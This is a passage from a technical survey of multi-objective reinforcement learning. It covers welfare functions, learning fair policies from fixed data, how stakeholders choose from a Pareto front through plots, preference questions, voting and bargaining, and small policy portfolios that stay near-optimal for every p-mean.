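A strictly increasing welfare function is therefore guaranteed to have its best policy on the front only under SER. The welfare function with $p = -2$ is strictly increasing, and it gives C a score of 4 in every run and the toss an average score of 2.65, yet C is off the front if the board may randomise.

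For any concave welfare function, including every p-mean with $p$ at most 1, the ESR score can never exceed the SER score, and the gap between them can be as large as possible. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability with one that always yields slightly less than 0.5 for each user. The first policy has the higher Nash welfare on average rewards, at 0.5, but its Nash welfare is 0 in every run. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) warn in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that an algorithm with a guarantee for SER therefore has none for ESR.

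### Computing the best policy for one welfare function

A board that has agreed on a welfare function needs only the best policy for that function, not a front. Researchers who combine several reward models for a language model usually choose a welfare function and optimize for it. According to Kim and colleagues, these researchers have proposed Nash welfare, egalitarian welfare and $\alpha$-fairness, which is another name for the p-mean family, with $\alpha = 1 - p$.

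The difficulty of the computation depends on the criterion. Fan and colleagues proved that maximising expected Nash welfare, the ESR version, is APX-hard, which means that for some fixed factor, no efficient algorithm can always get within that factor of the best score unless P = NP. The proof starts from a known hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people. Each item becomes a state in which the agent chooses who gets it. Nothing in this process is random, so the problem is hard even without uncertainty about the environment.

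The SER version, which uses the Nash welfare of the average rewards, is tractable because it counts a 50% chance of an item under a randomised policy as half an item. The board would find the easier problem attractive, but it might reject the answer because nobody ever receives half an item.

There are two methods for the harder version. One is Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning, which chooses actions by adding the rewards users have already received to those the agent still expects. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum and than mixtures of policies that each served one user. Fan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but the hardness result means it can't always find the best policy efficiently.

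Peng and colleagues provide an algorithm with a guarantee for problems with a fixed number of rewards and a smooth welfare function. It extends the Bellman equation to account for the time left and the rewards so far. They illustrate the need for this with a taxi that has three time steps and serves two neighbourhoods. The taxi can collect (3, 0) or (0, 2) by serving only one neighbourhood, or (1, 1) by giving a ride in the first, then driving to the second and giving a ride there. Maximising the product of the two rewards selects (1, 1), which no weighted sum would. To collect (1, 1), the taxi must act differently in the first neighbourhood once it has given a ride there.

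#### Learning from a fixed dataset

Training by trial and error is often too risky when the rewards belong to real people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, introduced the first method that maximises a non-linear welfare function using only recorded data. It uses SER and maximises

$$\sum_i u_i\big(V_i^{\pi}\big) - \beta\, D(\pi)$$

where $u_i$ is a concave function such as the logarithm, $D$ measures how far the policy's behaviour departs from the data, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is there because estimates become unreliable for behaviour that the data do not cover.

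The algorithm also learns a weight for each objective. For Nash welfare, the weight is 1 divided by the objective's average return, so objectives with lower average returns count for more. The weights alone are not enough to recover the policy, so they cannot serve as its label.

If the programme's board may randomise, it gets the highest product of the two groups' averages by running B eleven times in twelve and D otherwise, which averages (6.5, 3.25). The matching weights are 1/3 on group 1 and 2/3 on group 2. At these weights, B, D and all their mixes have the same weighted sum, so a learner that maximises that sum could return D. With the FairDICE penalty, there is only one best policy, and the same weights lead to it. Trying many weights could also find it, but this becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows.

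In one test, an agent moved through four rooms with three goals, each a separate objective. The data came from 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. The method maximised either the sum of returns or Nash welfare, and the researchers measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal.

| Policy | Sum of returns | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy that produced the data | 0.024 | 0.710 |
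| Trained for the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained for Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The policy trained to maximise the sum of returns favoured the nearest goal. The one trained to maximise Nash welfare achieved a total about 5% lower but made the returns almost equal. That is a small loss for the gain in fairness, but its size depends on the layout of the rooms. In the programme, moving from A to B lowers the total by 9% and still leaves group 1 with more than twice as much as group 2.

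### The case for a neutral front

Defenders of the front can accept almost everything above and still hold that a front should show what is possible and leave people to argue about what is desirable. On this view, the front contains no notion of welfare because engineers should not be the ones to choose it.

This argument is strong because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note, thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about how much inequality matters, and the theory of welfare functions cannot settle the dispute. A team that trains only the egalitarian policy has settled it for everyone affected, and the board never learns that A and B were possible. Changes of unit can also reverse how the sum and the minimum rank policies, but they leave the same policies on the front. People can use the front even if they agree with the economist Lionel Robbins that comparisons of welfare between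 people are meaningless.

Keeping outcomes separate from values also helps people find out what they disagree about. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. Trained on a single reward, it could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner might dispute that estimate, which would call for a better model, or accept it and think the risk worth taking, which would call for a different trade-off.

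Some trade-offs are also so favourable that people with very different values would accept them. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied about 40,000 videos that YouTube's algorithm had promoted. They traced a front between user engagement and a measure of video quality, and found that average quality could rise substantially with almost no loss of engagement. They hope to separate the problem of defining and measuring welfare, which social scientists have long studied, from the tools for optimising it.

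But the separation is incomplete, because people make value judgements before they draw the front. Rolf and colleagues define welfare as a sum over individuals, so their front cannot show how the gains are distributed. If the programme's board had recorded one total for both groups, the four policies would be worth 11, 10, 8 and 7, and the front would contain only A. Deciding which people share an objective, or comparing averages instead of single outcomes, can therefore determine the choice before the board sees any options.

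Neutrality is a good reason to show the board all four policies, but not to withhold information about welfare. The board could see the front with a note beside each policy: A is best for $p$ above 0.73, B for $p$ between −1.63 and 0.73, C for $p$ below −1.63, and D only if the groups are weighted unequally. The board would then know that it still has to decide how much inequality matters and whether the two groups' units are comparable. Portfolios develop this idea by using a few policies to cover a range of $p$.

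### When the objectives are goals

All of this assumes that each objective stands for a person or a group. "Objectives are not agents", Hayes and colleagues warn. Their doubts about using voting to balance one user's goals apply equally to treating the goals as competing players and finding a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium can even be Pareto-dominated. (Nash welfare is a different idea from the same mathematician, and under SER its best policy is never dominated if all rewards are positive.)

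The axioms behind the p-means also lose their justification. For the reservoir, symmetry would mean that a unit of flood protection and a unit of irrigation water count the same, whatever units are used. The Pigou–Dalton principle would favour transfers from the goal with the higher number to the goal with the lower one, though neither goal is a person who can be worse off. A government may care far more about one goal than the other without being unfair to anyone.

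Hayes and colleagues allow one exception, for an agent that cares about others and treats their utilities as its objectives. Fairness between objectives makes sense for such an agent because each objective measures how well somebody's life is going. But a person's utility usually depends on several goals. If the programme were a bus network, a score for group 1 that measured only journey times would leave out exhaust fumes, so a policy that was fair by that score could still be unfair to people living beside the depot.

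## How stakeholders choose from a front

Once training has produced a front, someone has to choose which policy to run. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, call this step the selection phase and argue that researchers have neglected it. They worked with the city of Amsterdam on traffic control in one of its busiest areas. They simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic under 256 settings and scored each setting on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. After they removed the dominated settings, 75 remained, so the city's experts had to choose among 75 settings by comparing 825 scores.

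Choosing from the table is difficult for reasons besides its size. The units may mean little to the people affected, who can judge the density of fine particles in the air more easily than an abstract pollution score. An average doesn't show who waits, and the table doesn't describe how a policy behaves. The numbers are also estimates, averaged over ten simulated runs, and small errors can change the choice. If B's true value for group 2 were 2 instead of 3, a board that multiplies the two groups' rewards would switch from B to C. The people choosing may also disagree.

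### Plots and maps

With two objectives, a scatter plot shows the whole front. For more objectives, *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) lists the common choices as parallel-coordinate plots, scatter plots for every pair of objectives, heat maps and radar charts. A parallel-coordinate plot gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each policy as a line that crosses each axis at the policy's value. For the programme, A's line would fall from the top of the first axis to the bottom of the second, and D's would rise from bottom to top. Lines that cross like this show a conflict, but only between neighbouring axes. Scatter plots show every pair, but 11 objectives need 55 plots, and following one policy through them all is hard.

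The survey uses four reservoirs on the Nile to illustrate the problem. A policy sets monthly water releases for 20 years. Egypt and Sudan want to avoid shortages, while Egypt and Ethiopia want hydropower. Even a simplified version with four objectives produced a cluttered parallel-coordinate plot. Highlighting the best policy for each objective makes the plot easier to read, but it draws attention to extreme policies, which may not suit anyone looking for a compromise. In the programme, the highlighted policies would be A and D.

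Interactive decision maps work more like topographical maps. Two objectives form the axes, and each contour shows the best achievable trade-offs between them for one level of a third objective. If the third objective were the programme's cost, one contour would show what the two groups could get on the full budget, and another, closer to the origin, would show what they could get on half of it. The contours do not cross, because a tighter budget can only shrink what is achievable. Sliders control further objectives, so the technique can handle up to about eight. The user picks a point on a contour, and the computer finds a policy that achieves it.

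In *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, Cibulski (2024) developed PAVED, an interactive display of Pareto fronts, and confirmed that it was useful to experts working on their own everyday decisions. Some organisations were still adopting it four years later. In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment comparing the four common kinds of plot. According to the survey by Osika and colleagues, the experiment found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once, so improving the plot can help only to a limited extent.

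Such tests are rare. The same survey finds few systematic studies of who the decision makers are or what help they need, and reports that much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions. Its Nile plots are illustrations and were not tested with the officials who would have to agree on the releases. Stakeholders also need help choosing among the options once they can see them. Oral (2023) reviewed 88 visualisation tools for decision making and found few that help people work out and apply their preferences.

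### Grouping policies by outcome and behaviour

Another way to make a large front manageable is to group similar policies and show one from each group. But policies with similar value vectors can behave very differently. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) changed Deep Sea Treasure so that treasures lie on both sides of the submarine's starting point. Two neighbouring policies on the front then have nearly the same values, although one heads left and the other right. If the left side were another country's waters, the difference would matter a great deal, but a plot of the front would not show it.

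Mone and colleagues' method records 50 runs of each policy and uses a neural network to summarise the states and actions as a point in a "behaviour space". It then flags neighbouring policies that are close on the front but far apart in behaviour space. On a simulated hopping robot with 160 policies, most neighbours behaved alike, but one flagged pair consisted of a policy that lunged forward with its torso and one that stayed upright and moved smoothly. For a pair flagged on the HalfCheetah robot, the researchers could barely see a difference in the videos. They leave it to people to decide whether a difference matters, since that depends on what the stakeholders care about.

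Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies by outcome and behaviour together. They summarise each policy by the five states in which its choice of action matters most, measured by

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the policy expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for groupings that are compact in both outcomes and behaviour, and offers several compromises between the two.

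In a driving simulation, Osika and colleagues found 12 policies that all avoided collisions but traded speed against staying in the right-hand lane. Groupings of these policies by outcome and by behaviour mostly agreed no better than chance. For example, three of the fastest policies had similar values, but two overtook readily and the third kept a long distance from the car in front. The researchers suggest showing non-technical users one representative policy per group, perhaps with a short video. This is sensible advice, but they based it on scores for the quality of the groups and their own viewing of the videos, and did not measure whether it helped anyone choose better.

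### Explaining one policy against another

A comparison of two policies can be very short. For example, choosing C over B gives group 2 one more unit and group 1 three fewer. The vase example from Hayes and colleagues works the same way, but it is an argument rather than a measurement of what people understand.

*TREX* tries to explain which parts of a policy's behaviour produce its trade-off. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, proceed as follows:

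1. Record a trained policy at one setting of the weights and cut the recordings into short segments.
2. Group similar segments, such as long leaps or short hops.
3. Train a copy of the policy on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one group.
4. Compare the copies' rewards. If leaving out a group raises one objective and lowers another, that behaviour helps set the trade-off.

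With equal weights on HalfCheetah, leaving out the group of small, slow hops raised the speed reward from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy-saving reward from 2,129 to 1,813. The hops therefore saved energy but reduced speed. Rajapakse and colleagues state this result the wrong way round in their discussion, which suggests that such explanations are easy to misread. The explanation also describes a copy of the policy, whose speed reward was about 10% below the original's. They checked the results by looking at images of the robot's movements and did not test whether the explanation helped users understand the policy.

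The word "interpretable" can also refer to a mathematical property. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains policies so that their parameters and performance have a locally linear relationship. This may make it easier for an engineer to see how changing the parameters moves a policy along the front, but linearity alone is no evidence that a resident or a patient could use the front to make a decision.

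### Asking people what they prefer

Instead of explaining the whole front, a computer can ask questions and narrow it down. Most people find it easier to compare two options than to give each a score. Suppose a board member judges policies by some p-mean of the two groups' rewards, but nobody knows which. Using the thresholds from the previous section, one answer leaves the following:

| Question | Answer | Values of $p$ left | Policies that could be best |
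|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | B | above −1.63 | A or B |
| B or C? | C | below −1.63 | C |
| A or C? | A | above 0.36 | A or B |
| A or C? | C | below 0.36 | B or C |

"B or C?" is the better question to ask first, because an answer of C settles the choice. If the member answers B, the next question is "A or B?", and the member should choose A above 0.73 and B below it.

All this depends on the member treating the groups equally. Suppose the member instead gives group 2 four times the weight of group 1 and adds up the results. B then scores 3.8, C scores 4 and D scores 5. The member truthfully answers that they prefer C to B, and the computer recommends C, although the member's favourite is D. Assuming a narrow family of preferences reduces the number of questions needed, but it can lead to a confident recommendation that is wrong.

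#### A more flexible model

Zintgraf and colleagues assume much less, only that a user never dislikes getting more of an objective. They represent the unknown utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every value vector an estimated utility and a measure of uncertainty. Similar vectors get similar estimates, so an answer about B also helps estimate the utility of policies near B.

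The model allows for mistakes. It treats each judgement as the true utility plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$P(\text{user prefers B to C}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\text{B}) - u(\text{C})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a member's utility is the geometric mean of the two rewards, B is worth 4.58 and C is worth 4. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the member would still answer "C" about one time in five. A single answer should therefore shift the estimates, not rule out policies for good.

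After each answer, the computer updates the model and picks the next policy to ask about. It favours policies that might improve on the best one so far, either because their estimated utility is high or because it is very uncertain. Two additions use the fact that more is better:

- At first, the model assumes that utility is a sum of the objectives with equal weights. With both groups' rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this would put B first in the programme. In simulations, this assumption helped early on but later held the model back, so the researchers dropped it after five questions.
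- The computer adds comparisons that nobody needs to answer. For B, it would record that (10, 6), the best value on each objective, is better than B, and that (1, 1), the worst on each, is worse.

The study also compared different kinds of question. In a pairwise question, the user compares the current favourite with a new option. In a ranking question, the user places the new option in an ordered list of everything seen so far. In simulations with five objectives, ranking led to better choices than pairwise questions, because a full order gives the model more information about the options the user did not rank first.

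#### What happened with real users

Zintgraf and colleagues recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look for a good job among 50 offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Participants answered on behalf of a fictional person whose tastes the instructions described. They had one minute for each kind of question, enough for about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 questions that involved either ranking jobs or sorting them into a best one, good ones and bad ones. They reached similar utility with all three kinds. Ranking was the most popular and sorting the least, even though slightly more people found ranking too much effort. Because the tastes were assigned, the study tested how well people could express given preferences, not whether the questions helped them form their own.

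Two traffic experts from Amsterdam then used the tool for the 75 settings, with no time limit.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | pairwise, then ranking | ranking, then pairwise |
| Pairwise: questions and time | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking: questions and time | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both participants preferred ranking and found the tool useful. They chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when answering pairwise questions, so the kind of question changed the final choice for at least one of them. The study shows that experts can choose a setting from a front with 11 objectives in minutes. It can't show that they chose the best one, because it had two participants and no independent measure of their preferences.

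#### Asking during training

Asking users about their preferences before training ends can keep the algorithm from searching parts of the front they do not want. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) combines the search for solutions with questions about preferences. The user can compare two solutions or say which objective most needs to improve. The method can model the user's utility with a simple formula or with a more flexible Gaussian process that never decreases as an objective rises, but the Gaussian process may need more answers.

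The programme shows the risk of asking members to choose too early. If the search has found only A and D when a member first chooses, and the member picks A, it may then concentrate on policies that favour group 1 and never find C. Asking during the search saves computation, which matters more when each policy takes days to train. Where a full set of policies already exists, as in Amsterdam, it makes sense to ask afterwards.

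### Choosing as a group

These methods help one person choose. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that when several people have different utility functions, what counts as a solution can change. The group also needs a procedure for choosing among the options.

#### Voting

Suppose the programme's board has nine members who rank the four policies as follows:

| Members | What they look at | Ranking |
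|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum of the rewards | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | Product of the rewards | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | Smaller reward, then the larger | C, B, A, D |

With the same preferences, the members choose a different policy under each of three reasonable voting rules. If each member votes for one policy, A wins with four votes. Under ranked-choice voting, the policy with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes move to those members' next choices. D drops out first, then B. B's two votes go to C, which beats A by five to four. Under the Borda count, a policy gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and B wins with 20 points, against 17 each for A and C.

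The result also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the algorithm also finds a policy worth (10.1, 0.8), which is much like A and belongs on the front. No member ranks it first, but four members place it between A and B. With five policies, first place is worth four points, and A now wins the Borda count by 26 to 25. The number of similar policies on a computed front often depends on the algorithm, so the choice of algorithm could decide the vote. Removing near-duplicates before the vote reduces this risk, but someone must decide which policies count as duplicates.

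*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) tests approval and ranked-choice voting on a list of transport policies, using simulated voters and repeating the vote over several rounds to get stable results. Such a simulation can help a city compare voting rules, but it does not replace asking residents. Any vote also assumes that voters can understand the options and that their votes should count equally, even if a policy affects some of them far more than others.

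#### Aggregating over all policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies ideas from voting to every possible policy instead of a list. It represents each policy as a point in a polytope, given by the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that the person likes no better. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant to them leaves the ranks unchanged, so the method doesn't require comparing one person's reward units with another's.

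One of their aims is quantile fairness, which means finding a policy that ranks as high as possible for the person who ranks it lowest. They prove that some policy ranks at least as high as $1/e$, or about 37%, of all policies for every person, however many people there are and however much their preferences differ. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass meets this bound. Any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of its volume on each side, and the policies that a person likes no better than the central one fill one side of such a cut.

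For the programme, the centre is the mix that runs each policy a quarter of the time, which averages (5.5, 3.5). Each group likes it at least as much as half of all mixes, but running B three-quarters of the time and D otherwise gives (5.5, 3.75), which dominates it. The best policy by quantile fairness runs B about 79% of the time and D otherwise. It averages about (5.75, 3.63), and each group prefers it to about 56% of all mixes.

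Alamdari and colleagues adapt other rules. Under one, any 30% of the people can veto 30% of the policies. Under another, each person approves of policies above a chosen rank, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Finding the winner is easy if the required rank is at most $1/e$ but NP-hard if above 7/8. Standard optimisation software can still solve practical cases.

In a simulation, an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when everyone gets the same, was 0.019 under quantile fairness, 0.286 when the researchers maximised the smallest reward and 0.439 when they maximised the sum. Part of this gap reflects the units. The researchers gave people rewards on different scales, which affect the sum and the minimum, but measured inequality after rescaling everyone's rewards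 to run from 0 to 1. The result is strong evidence for quantile fairness when units are arbitrary, and weaker evidence when people can compare their gains and losses.

The method also assumes accurate knowledge of everyone's reward function, up to scale, and is still partly vulnerable to duplicate options. If the programme's model listed A twice under different names, mixes containing A would take up more of the polytope. The recommended share of B would then rise from about 79% to about 96%, in group 1's favour, even though the real options were unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues' method avoids comparing people's units, but whoever defines the actions in the model can still influence the outcome.

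#### Negotiation

Votes and fairness rules bind people only if they accept the result. On the Nile, countries can refuse a deal, so what each would get without one matters. John Nash's standard bargaining model picks the option with the largest product of gains over these fallbacks. If both groups in the programme get 0 without an agreement, B has the largest product. If group 2 can get 3.5 on its own, it will refuse A and B. C then gives gains of 4 and 0.5, for a product of 2, and D gives gains of 1 and 2.5, for a product of 2.5. The groups would settle on D, which no p-mean selects. A front does not show these fallbacks, so negotiators need to add them to tell which policies the parties would accept.

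## Smaller sets of policies chosen for fairness or welfare

Negotiators may need the whole front, because almost any policy on it can be the best deal, depending on what each side would get if talks failed. A board that has to treat the two groups alike can use a smaller set. Even if it doesn't know how much to favour the worse-off group, it can drop policies that no such board would pick and policies that barely improve on others in the set.

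### One good policy for every p-mean

The p-means gave the programme's board three different answers: C for very low $p$, B in the middle and A near $p = 1$. Kim and colleagues don't ask the board to settle on a $p$. They compute a portfolio, a small set of policies $\Pi'$ that contains a nearly best one for every $p$ up to 1:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'} W_p(\pi)\ \geq\ \alpha\,\max_{\pi\in\Pi} W_p(\pi) \quad\text{for every } p\in[-\infty,1]$$

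Here $\Pi$ is the set of all available policies, $W_p(\pi)$ is the welfare of policy $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, whichever $p$ the board turns out to favour, some policy in the portfolio achieves at least 90% of the best possible welfare. The guarantee holds for both SER and ESR, but the board has to choose one before the computation starts.

For the programme's four deterministic policies, the portfolios compare as follows:

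| Portfolio | Lowest share of the best welfare | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | minimum |
| C | 0.727 | average |
| B | 0.75 | minimum |
| A and C | 0.845 | $p \approx 0.36$ |
| B and C | 0.909 | average |
| A, B and C | 1 | nowhere below the best |

D helps only if the board may randomise between policies and cares about averages. Otherwise, A scores at least as high for every $p$. Choosing B with probability 5/9 and D with probability 4/9 gives each group an average of 4.33, which beats C's minimum of 4. B and C together still reach 0.90 when measured against such mixes.

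A policy can achieve a high share of the best welfare and still give one group much less than another policy would. C alone achieves at least 72.7% of the best welfare for every $p$, but it gives group 1 only 4, while A would give it 10.

### How the search covers a range of p

There are infinitely many values of $p$, so the algorithm must handle whole intervals at once. It can do this because the p-mean of a fixed list of rewards never falls as $p$ rises. For example, B scores 3 at $p = -\infty$, 4.58 at $p = 0$ and 5 at $p = 1$. The best achievable score also never falls as $p$ rises.

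Suppose a policy scores 4 at $p = a$, and the best score at some higher value $b$ is 5. Anywhere between $a$ and $b$, the policy scores at least 4 and the best score is at most 5. So the policy achieves at least 80% of the best welfare throughout the interval, and nobody needs to check the values of $p$ in between.

The range has no lower end, so for $N$ stakeholders the search starts at

$$p_0 = -\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

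At $p_0$ and below, the p-mean is at most $1/\alpha$ times the smallest reward. A policy that is best at $p_0$ is therefore good enough for every lower $p$, including minus infinity. With two groups and $\alpha = 0.75$, $p_0$ is about −2.41. From there the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the current $p$ and add it to the portfolio.
2. Set $a$ to the current $p$ and $b$ to 1.
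3. If the policy's score at $a$ is at least $\alpha$ times the best score at $b$, the policy covers everything up to $b$. Go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, find the best score at the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. If the policy's score at $a$ is at least $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times that, move $a$ up to the midpoint. If not, move $b$ down to it. Return to step 3.
5. Make $b$ the current $p$. Stop if it is 1, and otherwise return to step 1.

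For the programme, the search needs the best policy at only four values of $p$. They are listed here in the order in which it tries them:

| $p$ | Best policy | Best score | C's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.41 | C | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 5.5 | 0.727 |
| −0.70 | B | 4.31 | 0.929 |
| 0.15 | B | 4.64 | 0.861 |

C goes into the portfolio first. It misses the target of 0.75 at $p = 1$, so the search tries the midpoint, −0.70. C passes the stricter test of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$ there, so $a$ moves up to −0.70. C just fails the stricter test at the next midpoint, 0.15, so $b$ moves down to 0.15, and C covers everything up to that value. B is best at 0.15, and its score there is 84% of 5.5, which is above the 75% target, so B covers the rest.

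The algorithm returns C and B. B alone would have met the target, so the algorithm does not always return the smallest portfolio. However, the two policies reach 0.909, well above the 0.75 requested.

### How many policies it takes

The stricter test in step 4 only speeds up the search. What keeps the portfolio small is that the best score has to grow from one policy to the next. Whenever the search stops short of $p = 1$, the best score at the new $p$ is more than $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times the best score at the old one. That growth has a ceiling. If every reward lies between $L$ and $U$, the best score can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa = U/L$ over the whole range. The portfolio therefore has at most $1 + 2\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$ policies, or in the shorthand of the theorem

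$$|\Pi'| = O\!\left(\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

With $\kappa = 10$, as in the programme, the limit is 17 policies for $\alpha = 0.75$ and 44 for $\alpha = 0.9$. The programme has only four policies, so the bound is not useful there. It is useful more generally because it does not depend on the number of stakeholders, $N$, whereas every bound on the approximate Pareto front grew exponentially with the number of objectives. The bound on the number of solves (searches for a best policy) does depend on $N$, but it grows only with $\ln\ln N$, which rises from 0.8 for ten stakeholders to 2.6 for a million.

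Adding stakeholders can still enlarge the portfolio by increasing $\kappa$. If a new group's rewards are a hundredth of anyone else's, $\kappa$ grows a hundredfold, and the limit on the portfolio's size for $\alpha = 0.9$ rises by about 87 policies.

Each solve may require training a policy, so Kim and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation and uses a fixed number of solves. It solves first at a low starting value of $p$ and then at $p = 1$. Next, for each gap between neighbouring values of $p$, it measures how well the policy from the lower end performs at the upper end. It then solves at the midpoint of the gap where that policy performs worst.

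Starting from −6.58 in the programme, this version finds C, then A, then C again at −2.79, and then B at −0.90. Four solves were enough to find all three useful policies, although the third found nothing new. A given budget of solves is not guaranteed to be enough. Training for a new $p$ can also start from the policy already found for a nearby one, since Kim and colleagues prove that this policy's welfare is close to the best for the new $p$.

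### Taxis, disaster aid and health calls

Kim and colleagues tested both versions in three settings, all with policies prepared in advance:

- **Taxi.** A taxi on a 6 × 6 grid serves four routes and can carry one passenger at a time. Each route is a stakeholder. The policies come from Welfare Q-learning, the method of Fan and colleagues, and the criterion is ESR.
- **Disaster aid.** An agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. Needs can grow if the agency doesn't meet them at once. The researchers generated 10,000 policies from rules such as "lowest income first" and mixtures of them, and used SER.
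- **Health calls.** ARMMAN, an Indian non-governmental organisation, sends mothers weekly automated voice messages with health information. Health workers can also phone a limited number of them each week to keep them listening. The experiment used data on 2,100 beneficiaries over 12 weeks, 200 policies with different priorities among social groups, and SER.

They measured each portfolio by the lowest share of the best welfare it achieved over a grid of values of $p$, with 1,000 values for the last two settings and 50 for the taxi. They compared the portfolios with policies that were best for randomly chosen values of $p$ and with policies drawn at random.

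| Setting | Policies | Full algorithm | Its solves | Budget version | Random $p$ | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| | 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.627 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
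| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The budget version uses one solve per policy. In the health setting, it reached 0.990 with seven solves, while the full algorithm needed 69 to reach 1.000. More solves did not always help the budget version, which stayed at 0.921 from the second policy to the fifth in the disaster setting.

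Random policies are a weak baseline, so random values of $p$ make a fairer comparison. With two policies, they came close to the full algorithm in the disaster and health settings. The full algorithm's advantage was clearest in the taxi setting, but its portfolio of eight policies there reached only 0.87, short of the 0.9 target that the theorem guarantees. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The theorem assumes that every solve is exact, which is rarely true when the solve relies on reinforcement learning.

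In the health results, one policy was within 8% of the best welfare for every $p$, so the choice of $p$ hardly mattered by that measure. Yet the three policies in a portfolio built for a target of only 0.60 treated age and education brackets quite differently. Policies with nearly equal welfare scores can differ greatly in who benefits, and this seems a better reason to show staff several policies than the small gain in welfare.

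### What the tests leave open

The need to limit computation in these tests is partly artificial. With 200 finished policies, a computer can score each one at every $p$ on the grid and pick a portfolio directly. Reducing the number of solves matters when each solve takes days of training, but the experiments do not cover that case.

The tests also did not compare the portfolios with a computed Pareto front, so they do not show how many policies a front would have contained, or how well the same number of policies would have done if an algorithm had picked them from the front by, say, hypervolume. This comparison would have been easy for the 200 health policies, and it would have helped justify the paper's remark that the front is typically large.

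The theorem applies only when rewards are above zero. The taxi earns 30 for each delivery, 0 for driving and −10 for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place, so $\kappa$ is undefined and the size bound does not apply. The rewards must also be comparable between stakeholders, with a common unit and a common zero. This is plausible for the health calls, where everyone's reward is counted in weeks of engagement. It would be harder to defend if one stakeholder's reward were income and another's were clean air.

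Every p-mean treats stakeholders identically, so none can account for unequal claims. If the programme's board owed group 2 more because of a past injustice, D might be the right choice, but a p-mean portfolio would not have to include it.

Nobody has shown that a portfolio helps people decide. Kim and colleagues write that their portfolios empower decision-makers, but report no test with ARMMAN's staff or anyone else. Their health experiment was a secondary analysis of existing data.

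Two of the same researchers have since applied the idea to other families of scoring rules. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) build portfolios for all weighted sums of the objectives, and for families of rules that range from the total cost to the largest cost anyone bears. They apply these portfolios to pharmacy closures, which leave some areas without access to medicines.

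Weighted sums can give one of the programme's two groups more weight than the other. The best pair of policies for weighted sums is A and D, at least one of which achieves 95% or more of the best score for any weighting. This pair has no policy in common with B and C, the best pair for p-means. A portfolio is small because somebody has decided which scoring rules to consider, and in this example that decision matters more than the choice of algorithm.

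### Lorenz dominance

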